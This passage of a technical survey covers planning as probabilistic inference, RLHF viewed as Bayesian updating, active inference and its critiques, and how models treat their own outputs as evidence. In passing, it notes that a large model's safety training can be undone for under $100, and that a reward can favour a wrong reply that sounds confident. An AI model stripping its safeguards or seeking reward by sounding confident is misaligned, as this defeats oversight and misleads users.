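where H(r) is the entropy of the choice. At r = 0.70 the first two terms come to −0.61 and the entropy to 0.61, for a total of 0. Always going right scores only −0.36 because it has no entropy. Without H(r), always going right still scores −0.36 but r = 0.70 scores −0.61, so the mouse should always go right. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Removing the policy's entropy from the objective of marginal inference, while keeping the entropy of the environment's responses, gives an exact planning method.

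Their method finds the policy with the largest value of

(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)]

where R is the total reward and λ sets the appetite for risk. As λ approaches zero, this becomes the expected reward. Removing the policy's entropy doesn't remove the optimism by itself. At λ = 1 the gamble is worth log 30.5, or 3.4, so the agent always prefers it to the sure 2. It prefers the sure reward only if λ is below about 0.38. The mouse's failure to commit and the gambler's optimism are thus separate faults with separate corrections.

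The exact method becomes impractical when a state has many components, such as a network of computers that can each be up or down. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues therefore developed value belief propagation, an approximation that passes messages between components. They tested it on 5,000 random problems with a single all-or-nothing reward at the end. The problems were small enough to compute the other types of inference exactly. When the dynamics were highly random, value belief propagation estimated the achievable reward better and chose better actions than exact versions of the other types. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better.

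They also used six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems in each. In the four domains with very little randomness, the new method was competitive with the best earlier ones. In the two more random domains, it clearly beat a version of the marginal MAP planner that came second in the 2018 competition. Marginal MAP has trouble with randomness because it fixes its actions in advance, so a mouse that plans two moves this way can't correct for a slip on the first. In another test, an agent could give up some reward to reduce its need to react to its environment. The marginal MAP planner did so and earned 0.33, while value belief propagation kept reacting and earned 1. The new method's largest advantage was on synthetic problems that were more random than any of the competition domains.

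### Inferring a whole policy

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, treats the policy itself as the unknown quantity. A deterministic policy π fixes one action for every state, and its probability is

P(π) ∝ exp(J(π))

where J(π) is its expected total reward. Since J already averages over chance events, a policy gets no credit for lucky outcomes. To act, the agent uses the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution would choose each action. The mouse has only two deterministic policies, so with a reward of 5 for cheese it goes right with probability 0.88. This matches Levine's corrected version.

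Tolpin's method and maximum entropy control differ when an agent can return to the same state. Suppose a mouse can eat for a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or wait for no reward. After waiting, there is a 50% chance that it faces the same choice again and a 50% chance that the episode ends. Always eating has an expected reward of 1 and always waiting has 0, so Tolpin's method gives eating a probability of e / (1 + e) ≈ 0.73. Maximum entropy control gives it a probability of about 0.55. In Tolpin's model, the mouse follows one fixed policy, so if it waits once, it waits every time. Under maximum entropy control, it chooses again on each return and gets an entropy bonus for each choice, which makes waiting more attractive.

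The methods compare as follows, with a reward of 5 for the mouse's cheese and the gamble's rewards as above:

| Method | Mouse goes right | Agent takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conditioning | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Fixed dynamics, with entropy | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Posterior over policies | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Planning inference, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planning inference, λ near 0 | 1 | 0 |

Tolpin compared an approximate version of policy inference with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard maximum entropy algorithm, over 25 training runs in each setting. In grid worlds, Soft Actor-Critic often moved towards the outer walls because this raised its entropy. Policy inference avoided this, since an agent with a fixed policy of walking into a wall can leave its square only by slipping. In blackjack, where the best possible average is a loss of 0.06 per game, policy inference lost 0.19 and Soft Actor-Critic lost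 0.32. With rewards 100 times larger, policy inference lost 0.12. Soft Actor-Critic lost 0.08 when Tolpin cut its entropy weight by the same factor. Tolpin presents these results as showing how the objectives differ, not which algorithm is better.

In a driving problem with flat tyres, policy inference reached the goal 47% of the time with the original rewards and 57% of the time with rewards one fifth as large. Larger rewards should concentrate an exact posterior on the best policies, so the lower success rate with the original rewards is probably due to approximating the posterior. Multiplying every reward by five does not change how an ordinary planner behaves, but in policy inference it strengthens the agent's preferences.

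### Preferences stated as probabilities

All these methods start from rewards. In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Tomer Dobkin instead start from how often an agent would choose each option. Bob and Alice each go to the first of two bars 55% of the time, and Alice wants to meet Bob. Conditioning her choice on a meeting gives

0.55² / (0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.60

If Alice only cares about meeting Bob, this is a mistake, because she should always go to the first bar. The calculation treats Bob's future location as if she could already see it.

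The mistake can be worse when Alice wants to avoid Bob. Her best policy is to go to the second bar every time, which avoids him 55% of the time. An earlier algorithm for pursuit problems conditions each of her choices on a single guess about where Bob will go and treats that guess as known. Tolpin and Dobkin show that it would send her to the second bar only 55% of the time and predict that she always avoids him.

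Their remedy is stochastic conditioning, which conditions on a distribution D for an uncertain quantity y instead of on one value:

P(y ~ D | x) = exp(Σ_y D(y) log P(y | x))

This averages the logarithms over chance before exponentiating, as Levine's correction does. The strength of Alice's wish to meet Bob becomes the probability that she would follow him to a bar if she knew where he was going and otherwise had no preference. If this probability is 0.90, she goes to the first bar with probability 0.60. If it is 0.99, she goes to the first bar with probability 0.66. Her probability of going there approaches 1 as her wish becomes absolute.

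Tolpin and Dobkin conjecture that preferences are naturally probabilistic and that rewards are an indirect way to describe them. Their example is a man who eats eggs on most mornings and porridge on others, and who would be less happy if he had to eat eggs every day. The conjecture fits cases in which people value variety, but it fits the mouse less well, because going left lowers the mouse's chance of getting cheese and the example gives it no reason to want variety.

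### Fine-tuning a language model

A common way of training language models has the same mathematical form. A language model assigns a probability to every text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its texts score well, with a penalty for moving away from the original model p₀. The adjusted model p should maximise

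E_p[r(y)] − β KL(p‖p₀)

where r(y) is the reward for text y. Here β is the weight of the penalty, so a larger β weakens the effect of the reward, the opposite of its role in the softmax policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible p is

p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The original model is the prior, and the exponential plays the part of the optimality variable's table. The proof takes one step. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns the objective into

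β log Z − β KL(p‖p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when p = p\*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity to measure how far a trained model falls short of the optimum.

Suppose a model has three possible replies to a question, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the best probabilities are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. With β = 0.5, they are 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, and as β approaches zero, the probability of the third reply approaches one. A reply with a prior probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models rarely give a text zero probability, but that the probability can be astronomically small.

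The posterior's optimism doesn't arise when a model writes a single reply, because adding a word to a text always produces the same longer text. The environment is deterministic, like the dry floor. The optimism can arise when the model acts as an agent, because search results and users' replies may be random. An exact posterior would then make helpful search results more likely than they are. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the equivalence for whole trajectories, but its proof assumes that the trained policy can match the target distribution exactly. A policy usually can't do this in a random environment, since it controls only the model's own actions.

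The Bayesian view explains the penalty. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the texts with the highest reward, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which maximising reward made texts less fluent and less varied. The Bayesian view also covers methods that leave the model unchanged. For instance, generating replies and discarding the unacceptable ones samples from the original model conditioned on acceptability.

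Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. They point out that maximising reward without the penalty degrades the model, while a method outside reinforcement learning, which minimises a different divergence, works about as well as the usual one. Later results weaken the first point. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several recent projects that improved performance without any penalty, mainly on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

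Mittal and colleagues compare two ways of training models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. One rewards correct answers, and the other, called sharpening, raises the probability of texts that are already likely under the model. On a test of 500 problems, one model scored 66.9% after being rewarded for correct answers. With sharpening, it peaked at 63.5% and fell to 19.6% by the end of training. When they combined the reward with a penalty, weaker penalties gave better and more stable results. The tests measure only how often a single attempt is correct, so they wouldn't detect a loss of variety.

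When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, lowering β towards zero brings p\* closer to the original model conditioned on being correct. When β is exactly zero, any mixture of correct answers is optimal, including one memorised solution repeated every time. The formula then no longer determines which solutions the model will produce, and they depend on the training algorithm.

The training algorithm matters even with a penalty, because developers can't compute p\* by listing every text and have to approximate it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the training early at a given distance from the original model. At that distance, the penalties increase the reward model's score but don't produce more of what people want. Korbak and colleagues also mention that during RLHF, the expected reward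 rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, a pattern their account doesn't explain.

The more recent *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) keeps the Bayesian form but calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and the result a generalised Bayesian update. An ordinary likelihood is the probability of an observation, but here someone has only chosen to exponentiate a score. In RLHF the score comes from a model of human judgements, and in two major studies the people who made those judgements agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. If the third reply in the example was wrong but got its reward of 2 by sounding confident, halving β would still raise its probability from 0.21 to 0.52.

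## Active inference, or goals written as predictions

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, starts from probabilities, whereas most methods in the previous section start from rewards and convert them into probabilities. The theory describes the brain as constantly predicting its sensory input. When a prediction fails, an animal can correct its beliefs or change the world to make the prediction come true. In this theory, a goal is a prediction that the agent tries to make come true instead of correcting.

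In Daniel Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit, who leads a research group on AI alignment, gives body temperature as an example of a goal written as a prediction. Evolution has fixed the brain's prediction that the body will be warm. Feeling cold doesn't revise this prediction, so the error persists until the animal warms up. People also learn predictions that serve the fixed one, such as that they will wear a jacket outside in winter. Without any fixed predictions, Kulveit says, the system would explore a bit and otherwise try to make its environment more predictable.

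The agent has a preference distribution p̃(o), which gives high probability to the outcomes o that it wants. Its logarithm, log p̃(o), takes the place of a separate utility function. If the mouse's p̃ gives cheese a probability of 0.9, the utility of success exceeds that of failure by log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2. A softmax mouse with β = 2.2 has the same preferences. A stronger preference for cheese requires a probability closer to one.

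### Free energy, present and future

An agent that observes o and wants to infer a hidden state x can hold any distribution q(x) as its belief. The variational free energy of that belief is

F = E_q[log q(x) − log p(o, x)] = −log p(o) + KL(q(x)‖p(x|o))

The term −log p(o) is the surprisal, which is large when the observation is improbable. It doesn't depend on q, so the free energy is lowest when q is the exact posterior.

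For example, the mouse thinks the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and then it takes a sniff that points left. Sniffs are accurate 80% of the time, so the probability of a sniff pointing left was 0.26, and the surprisal is 1.35. If the mouse keeps its old belief, the free energy is 1.47. If it lowers its probability that the cheese is on the right to the correct value of 0.69, the free energy falls to 1.35.

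Planning is harder because the observations haven't arrived yet. An active inference agent scores each plan π by its expected free energy, which averages over the observations the plan is likely to bring:

G(π) = E_q[log q(x|π) − log p̃(o, x)]

If the agent's inference is accurate, this splits into two parts:

G(π) = KL(q(o|π)‖p̃(o)) + E_q[H(o|x)]

The first part, called risk, is the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. The second, called ambiguity, is the average entropy of the observation when the state is known. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) notes that preferences can also apply to hidden states instead of observations. Rearranging the terms gives another form:

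G(π) = −E_q[log p̃(o)] − expected information gain about x

Suppose the mouse can face the wind or turn away from it before choosing a direction. If it faces the wind, the smell points to the cheese 80% of the time. If it turns away, the smell points left or right at random. The mouse has no preference between the two smells, so p̃ gives each a probability of 0.5.

| | Face the wind | Turn away |
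|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.12 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The mouse should face the wind. This action has a higher risk, because the smell would point right 74% of the time while the preference distribution is an even mix, but its lower ambiguity outweighs the added risk. In the second form, both actions have an expected free energy of 0.69 before information is counted, and the information from facing the wind reduces that action's total by 0.07.

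A single sniff had no value in the influence diagram, but it does under expected free energy. An active inference mouse would therefore give up a little of what it prefers for information that can't change its next move.

### Where the curiosity comes from

Proponents often present this curiosity as a consequence of inference. An agent that minimises free energy now, they argue, must expect to keep doing so, and expected free energy is what free energy becomes when the observations are still unknown. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute the last step. They carry variational free energy into the future term by term and get a different quantity, the free energy of the future:

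FEF(π) = E_q[log q(x|o) − log p̃(o, x)]

The first term here is the agent's belief after the observation, whereas G uses the belief before it. Subtracting the expected information gain from the whole expression gives G exactly, so Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity is there "by construction".

For the mouse, the free energy of the future is 0.69 in both directions, which gives it no reason to face the wind. Millidge and colleagues go further and say that such an agent would explore as little as possible, because information gain appears as a penalty when they split the free energy of the future into accuracy and complexity. For the mouse, better accuracy exactly cancels that penalty.

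They also point out that variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, so an agent that minimises it lowers that bound. The free energy of the future is likewise an upper bound on expected surprisal. Expected free energy is normally below expected surprisal, so minimising it can widen the gap between the two.

Their own proposal is to minimise the divergence between the whole future the agent predicts, including hidden states, and the one it prefers. This objective contains the same information gain and has a simple rationale, but it also rewards unpredictable observations. In the wind example, that reward outweighs the information gain. The divergence is 0.12 when the mouse faces the wind and 0 when it faces away, because random smells match the even mix it prefers. The mouse therefore faces away.

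In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, the Eindhoven researchers Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) respond by changing the agent's model while keeping the definition of variational free energy. They add three "epistemic priors", which raise the probability of plans that keep many states reachable, of states with predictable observations, and of observations that would teach the agent about unknown features of its environment. They prove that minimising ordinary variational free energy in the enlarged model minimises expected free energy plus a cost for changing beliefs.

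This proof answers the objection that expected free energy needs special algorithms outside inference. It answers Millidge and colleagues less well, because the priors depend on q, the belief the agent is still computing, and the researchers chose them to produce the required terms. Probability theory does not require an agent to have these priors.

### Which corrections matter

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) makes these choices explicit. It starts from marginal inference, which minimises variational free energy in a model that includes the agent's preferences, and lists the entropy terms that turn it into other kinds of planning. In the paper's table, θ stands for unknown fixed features of the environment, such as a map.

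| Objective | Terms added |
|---|---|
| Marginal inference | none |
| Cross-entropy planning | + H(action given previous state) |
| Risk-minimising planning | the above, − H(next state given previous state and action) |
| Full expected free energy planning | the above, + 2H(observation given state and θ) − H(observation given state) |

The agent minimises the total, so it avoids entropies that are added and seeks those that are subtracted. The first term, the planning correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, makes the agent commit to a policy. In the last row, one copy of the doubled entropy penalises ambiguity, and the other combines with the final term to reward novelty, the information the agent expects to gain about θ.

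An earlier table, in Nuijten and Lukashchuk's *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025), had neither the planning correction nor the novelty term in its row for active inference. The set of terms changed within a year, which suggests that the terms are design choices.

Nuijten and colleagues tested the objectives in three grid worlds with hidden layouts:

- In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes that it senses poorly from a distance. Scanning costs a step and makes all later observations nearly exact.
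- In RockSample, the agent can check any of three rocks for a single noisy reading of its quality. It can then sample rocks, which pays off only if they are good, or leave for a reward of 1.
- In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among pits and a monster. A scan sharpens its clues for one step only.

They also included an older algorithm that uses epistemic priors but leaves out novelty. The results are averages over 1,000 episodes:

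| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Cross-entropy planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Older algorithm, no novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full expected free energy planning | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The planning correction alone made little difference. The term for the next state helped only in Wumpus World, where the agent's moves sometimes slip. Penalising ambiguity was enough in Frozen Lake, because a scan permanently improves the agent's observations. In the other two worlds, a check or scan improves only one observation, and only the full method assigned value to the information that observation would provide. In RockSample, the agent using the full method retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks, while agents using the other methods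 went straight to the exit.

Every method in the experiments except marginal inference includes the planning correction, so the results don't show how the epistemic terms perform without it. The planners also hold their beliefs about θ fixed while planning. They can't account for the fact that checking a rock would let them sample only the good ones, so they see no value in checking unless the objective rewards it directly. The mouse in the influence diagram valued two sniffs without any such reward, because it planned a response to each possible smell. The experiments included no planner of that kind, so it remains unclear whether the epistemic terms would improve one.

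The terms in the full method have opposing effects, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge, and the researchers had to tune a damping setting for each environment.

### Anything with a Markov blanket

Friston's larger claim, the free energy principle, extends well beyond brains. It relies on the Markov blanket, which in a Bayesian network consists of a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given these, the variable is independent of everything else in the network. In the harbour town example, the storm's blanket is the air pressure, the ferry and the engine.

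Friston applies the idea to physical things. A bacterium's interior interacts with its surroundings only through a blanket, which has two parts. The interior doesn't directly influence the sensory states, and the surroundings don't directly influence the active states. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, argue in two steps that any such thing can be described as performing Bayesian inference:

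1. If a system has settled into a steady state, its average motion combines a drift towards more probable states with a circulation among equally probable ones.
2. Each state of the blanket goes with an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. An observer can pair these up and treat the internal state as a belief about the outside. The drift then looks like belief updating.

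In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found errors in the original 2013 version of this argument. Papers on the principle had used two definitions of a Markov blanket. One requires that the inside and outside don't directly influence each other's motion, and the other that they are statistically independent given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that meet either definition without the other. They also gave a counterexample that meets both definitions but violates the lemma that rewrites a system's motion as minimising free energy. Their critique doesn't affect models that assume from the start that an agent minimises expected free energy, such as the planners above.

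In their reply, Friston and colleagues concede that the principle applies only to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, where no state is influenced by all the others, and that early papers left this out. They also accept that the belief assigned to an internal state can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. They argue that this is harmless if the gap is roughly constant, because the drift then has the same direction, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They still claim that settling into a steady state can be read, though only on average, as "approximating approximate Bayesian inference", which is a much weaker claim than that every such system minimises free energy.

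*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a thesis by a collaborator of Friston's, says that the free energy principle began as a physicist's intuition and tries to give it rigorous foundations. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, argue that a later critique about linear systems misinterprets how surprisal and free energy are related. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, claims only that systems which maintain themselves can, "under suitable assumptions", be described as if they minimise free energy.

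Even if the mathematics holds, a Markov blanket in a model may not correspond to a real boundary. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, use the knee-jerk reflex as an example. Either a command from the patient's brain or a doctor's hammer can activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. The hammer and the command share a child, so the hammer belongs to the command's Markov blanket. If the blanket marks the edge of the agent, the doctor's hammer is one of the patient's sensory states. Adding more steps between the hammer and the neurons would remove the hammer from the blanket, but then the boundary would depend on how much detail the modeller includes.

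Friston and colleagues had already noted that the rule about parents and children doesn't carry over directly to the physical coupling in a dynamical system. This weakens both the hammer example and the 2013 simulation that popularised the idea, in which Friston used the same rule to find a membrane-like blanket among interacting particles. Bruineberg and colleagues find that membrane unsurprising, since the particles interact only at short range.

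They recommend separating two projects. In one, scientists ask whether an organism uses a model to infer its surroundings, and blankets are just a statistical tool. In the other, scientists use blankets to find the real boundaries of organisms, which requires philosophical assumptions that the mathematics doesn't supply. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reply that the two uses lie on a continuum. Another commentary, *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), argues that even if one accepts physical blankets, they can't serve the purpose their proponents intend.

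### Language models as unusual active inference agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applies active inference to large language models. Training a model to predict text corresponds to perception, because it adjusts the model to reduce prediction error. The model's outputs correspond to actions, because they affect the world when people follow its plans, publish its text or connect it to other software.

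On this account, language models lack a fast loop from action back to perception. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once. A language model's effects on the world reach its successors only if they appear in later training data, and Kulveit and colleagues estimated a new generation came about once a year. They expected the loop to tighten as developers trained models on earlier models' outputs, on conversations with users, or continuously during use. They predicted models would then become more like agents and start to change the world to match their predictions.

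They also predicted that systems that can act would be more self-aware. Someone who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand. A system that only watches can't run this test, and it has less need for a model of itself.

A model's own words become part of its input as it writes, which seems to close the loop, but Kulveit points out in Filan's interview that this happens after most of the learning is over. He speculates that if a model learned its picture of cause and effect without acting, that picture may be hard to correct later. This applies best to models that learn mainly by predicting text. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at acting during training, but Kulveit and colleagues consider it only a minimal version of the loop because what the model does after release still doesn't feed back.

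Models trained only to predict text also lack fixed predictions like the one about body temperature. Kulveit suggests that later training partly supplies them, by fixing the model's beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan objects that anyone can undo a large model's safety training for under $100, which would be surprising if the training had instilled something that fundamental. Kulveit agrees that the mechanisms differ, since a person builds their whole model of the world around the fixed predictions, while a language model gets them after it has already learned its model of the world.

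## Whether an agent's own actions are evidence or interventions

A model that has learned to predict an expert's actions can act in the expert's place by sampling from its predictions. While the model only watches, the expert's actions are evidence about the world, because the expert may know something the model can't see. Once the model acts for itself, its actions reflect only what it already believed, so it shouldn't treat its own choices as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "self-delusions" for the errors that result from ignoring this difference.

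### The prize and the frog

Their main example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Θ is the number of the box with the prize, and both boxes are equally likely to hold it. A is the box that someone opens, and O is what they find inside. The expert knows Θ and always opens the box with the prize. The model learns from records that include A and O but not Θ.

```
      Θ   (hidden: which box has the prize)
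    ↙   ↘
   A  →  O
```

Θ is a hidden confounder, since it influences both the expert's choice and what is in the opened box. When the expert opens box 1, an observer should conclude that the prize is there:

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

Now the model chooses in the expert's place. It gives each box a probability of ½ of containing the prize, so it picks one at random. If it conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked.

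Treating the choice as an intervention deletes the arrow from Θ to A, so the choice carries no information about Θ:

P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) = P(Θ = 1) = ½

P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

A model that conditions on the agent's own choice wrongly treats an intervention as evidence, like someone who pushes a barometer's needle to "low" and then expects a storm.

The second calculation depends on the direction of the arrows. If opening a box made the prize appear inside it, the arrow would run from A to Θ, and do(A = 1) would guarantee that box 1 has the prize. Both graphs fit the expert's records equally well, so the records alone don't determine which calculation to use.

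No correction is needed if the model's input includes Θ. Conditioning and intervening then give the same prediction, because Θ blocks the path that runs backwards from A. The difference is small when other observations reveal Θ. For example, a camera on a car usually shows what the human driver was reacting to, so the driver's actions add little information for a model that imitates the driver.

### Learning only from the effects of actions

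Ortega had described the problem earlier with Daniel Braun in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009). They imagine a statistician who fits a model to some data and then uses it to simulate a new data point. She wouldn't add the simulated point to her data, because it only reflects what the model already contains. But if she sends the point to the source of the data and the source responds, the response is real evidence, and she can interpret it only if she remembers what she sent. She therefore has to keep the simulated point as an input without counting it as evidence, which is what do() achieves.

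Their Bayesian control rule applies this to an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. For each possible environment m, the agent has a model of what it would observe and the policy of an expert suited to that environment. After a series of actions a and observations o, its belief is

P(m | do(a₁), o₁, …, do(aₜ), oₜ) ∝ P(m) ∏ₖ P(oₖ | m, earlier events, aₖ)

Ordinary conditioning would also multiply by the probability that the expert for m would have taken each action, but the control rule leaves out those factors. To act, the agent draws one environment from its current belief and does what the expert for that environment would do. This is Thompson sampling, a simple and common heuristic for trying out uncertain options.

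Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derive the control rule by minimising a single objective, the expected KL divergence of the agent's behaviour and predictions from those of the right expert. The solution is the control rule if past actions count as interventions, and ordinary Bayesian updating if they count as observations.

In a test with two environments, one expert outputs 1 in 90% of cases and its environment returns 1 in 60% of cases. The other expert and environment favour 0 in the same proportions. A conditioning agent changes the odds between the environments by a factor of 9 with each action, but only 1.5 with each observation. In Ortega and Braun's simulations, this agent sometimes settled permanently on the wrong expert, while the agent that followed the control rule always settled on the right one.

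Ortega and colleagues show the same effect in a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown chances of reward. One of five arms gives a reward 75% of the time, and each of the others does so 25% of the time. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. If arm 3 is the best, the probability of that pull and result is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If another arm is the best, it is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. A conditioning agent therefore raises its probability that arm 3 is the best from 0.20 to 0.33, while an agent that treats the pull as an intervention lowers it to 0.08.

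Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. One conditioning agent settled on the best arm, and the other two mostly pulled a bad one. The three intervening agents together pulled the best arm 14 times out of 15 in the last five rounds.

The control rule doesn't always find the right policy. Ortega and Braun point out that if two environments differ only in a place the agent rarely visits, the agent gathers no evidence to tell them apart. They prove convergence only under conditions that exclude such cases. The rule also isn't the best possible plan for learning and acting. The mouse sniffed twice because the smells could change its later choice, while an agent using Thompson sampling explores only because it is unsure which expert to copy.

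### Teaching a model the difference

A trained neural network usually offers no way to delete an arrow. It takes a history and returns a prediction, so it has to learn during training to treat its own actions as interventions. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method with two kinds of feedback, which in the prize-or-frog game works as follows:

1. A simulator places the prize and tells the expert, but not the model, where it is.
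2. The model predicts which box the expert would open, then opens a box drawn from its own prediction.
3. The expert reveals which box it would have opened, and the model is scored on the probability it gave to that box. This is the counterfactual signal, because the expert's choice is never carried out.
4. The model predicts what is in the box it opened and is scored on what it finds. This is the factual signal.

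The model opens boxes without knowing where the prize is, so it finds a frog half the time and learns to assign the prize a probability of ½. If it had trained on the expert's records, it would have learned to predict the prize every time. Over many rounds, the same training teaches it to predict the expert's next action with its own past actions treated as interventions, written do().

This method needs an expert who can respond to situations that the model creates. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough, because if the model picks a different action from the one in a recording, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording may start with the model's action, but it may come from a case with a different Θ. More recordings don't solve this, because the confounding affects all of them. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem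 and expected it to require assumptions about the hidden variable.

### Tests on language models

A language model is an obvious candidate for self-delusion, because its own words and the user's words enter the same context. Here Θ could be anything the writers of the training text knew but the model doesn't, such as what a restaurant is serving. A person who writes "cheeseburgers are on the menu" has usually seen the menu. A model that writes the same sentence by chance may treat it as evidence about the menu. A model that treated the sentence as an intervention would still keep it in context, because it needs the sentence to understand the user's reply.

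Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have measured several related effects. None of the experiments below has a hidden confounder like the one in the prize-or-frog game, so they can show that models rely too much on their own outputs, but not that a hidden confounder is the reason.

The closest match is an experiment by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx", and sometimes added advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21.

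When the model gets no advice, seeing its own first answer gives it no new information about the city. Its confidence was nearly perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden and about 0.21 too high when it was visible. By comparison, if a model is 75% sure and counts its own answer as an independent opinion that is right 75% of the time, its confidence would rise to 90%.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying. On an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, they replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. So it does reconsider the question, at least when the mistake is obvious.

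In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that models distinguish their own words from the user's, but correct errors less often in their own. Tsui inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own reply and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this gap, so the models often had the knowledge to correct themselves.

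Tsui attributes the gap to fine-tuning data, which contains very few examples of writers correcting themselves. Fine-tuning on 5,306 such examples reduced the gap by 76%. The effect is smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui presented these as the user's mistakes, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, although they may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the others. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that several training methods improve self-correction but do not explain why a model has more trouble detecting an error in a word it has produced.

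Models can also infer from their past outputs how reliable the writer is. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of errors. They scored each step by whether the model added the right amount to its previous total, so an earlier error didn't count twice.

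The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This included models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history was correct. This behavior makes some sense for a model that predicts text, because a writer who has made many errors will probably make more. But the task was to add correctly, and the dictionary contained all the necessary information.

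Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at tasks instead of continuing a pattern, or that earlier turns may have influenced them less because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. Removing old turns also helped models that didn't reason.

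Bandit experiments come closer to Ortega and colleagues' example. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 models histories of random pulls on ten arms, with the last pull repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model (2 billion parameters) chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues attribute this bias to supervised pre-training, because systems trained to imitate demonstrations show a similar one.

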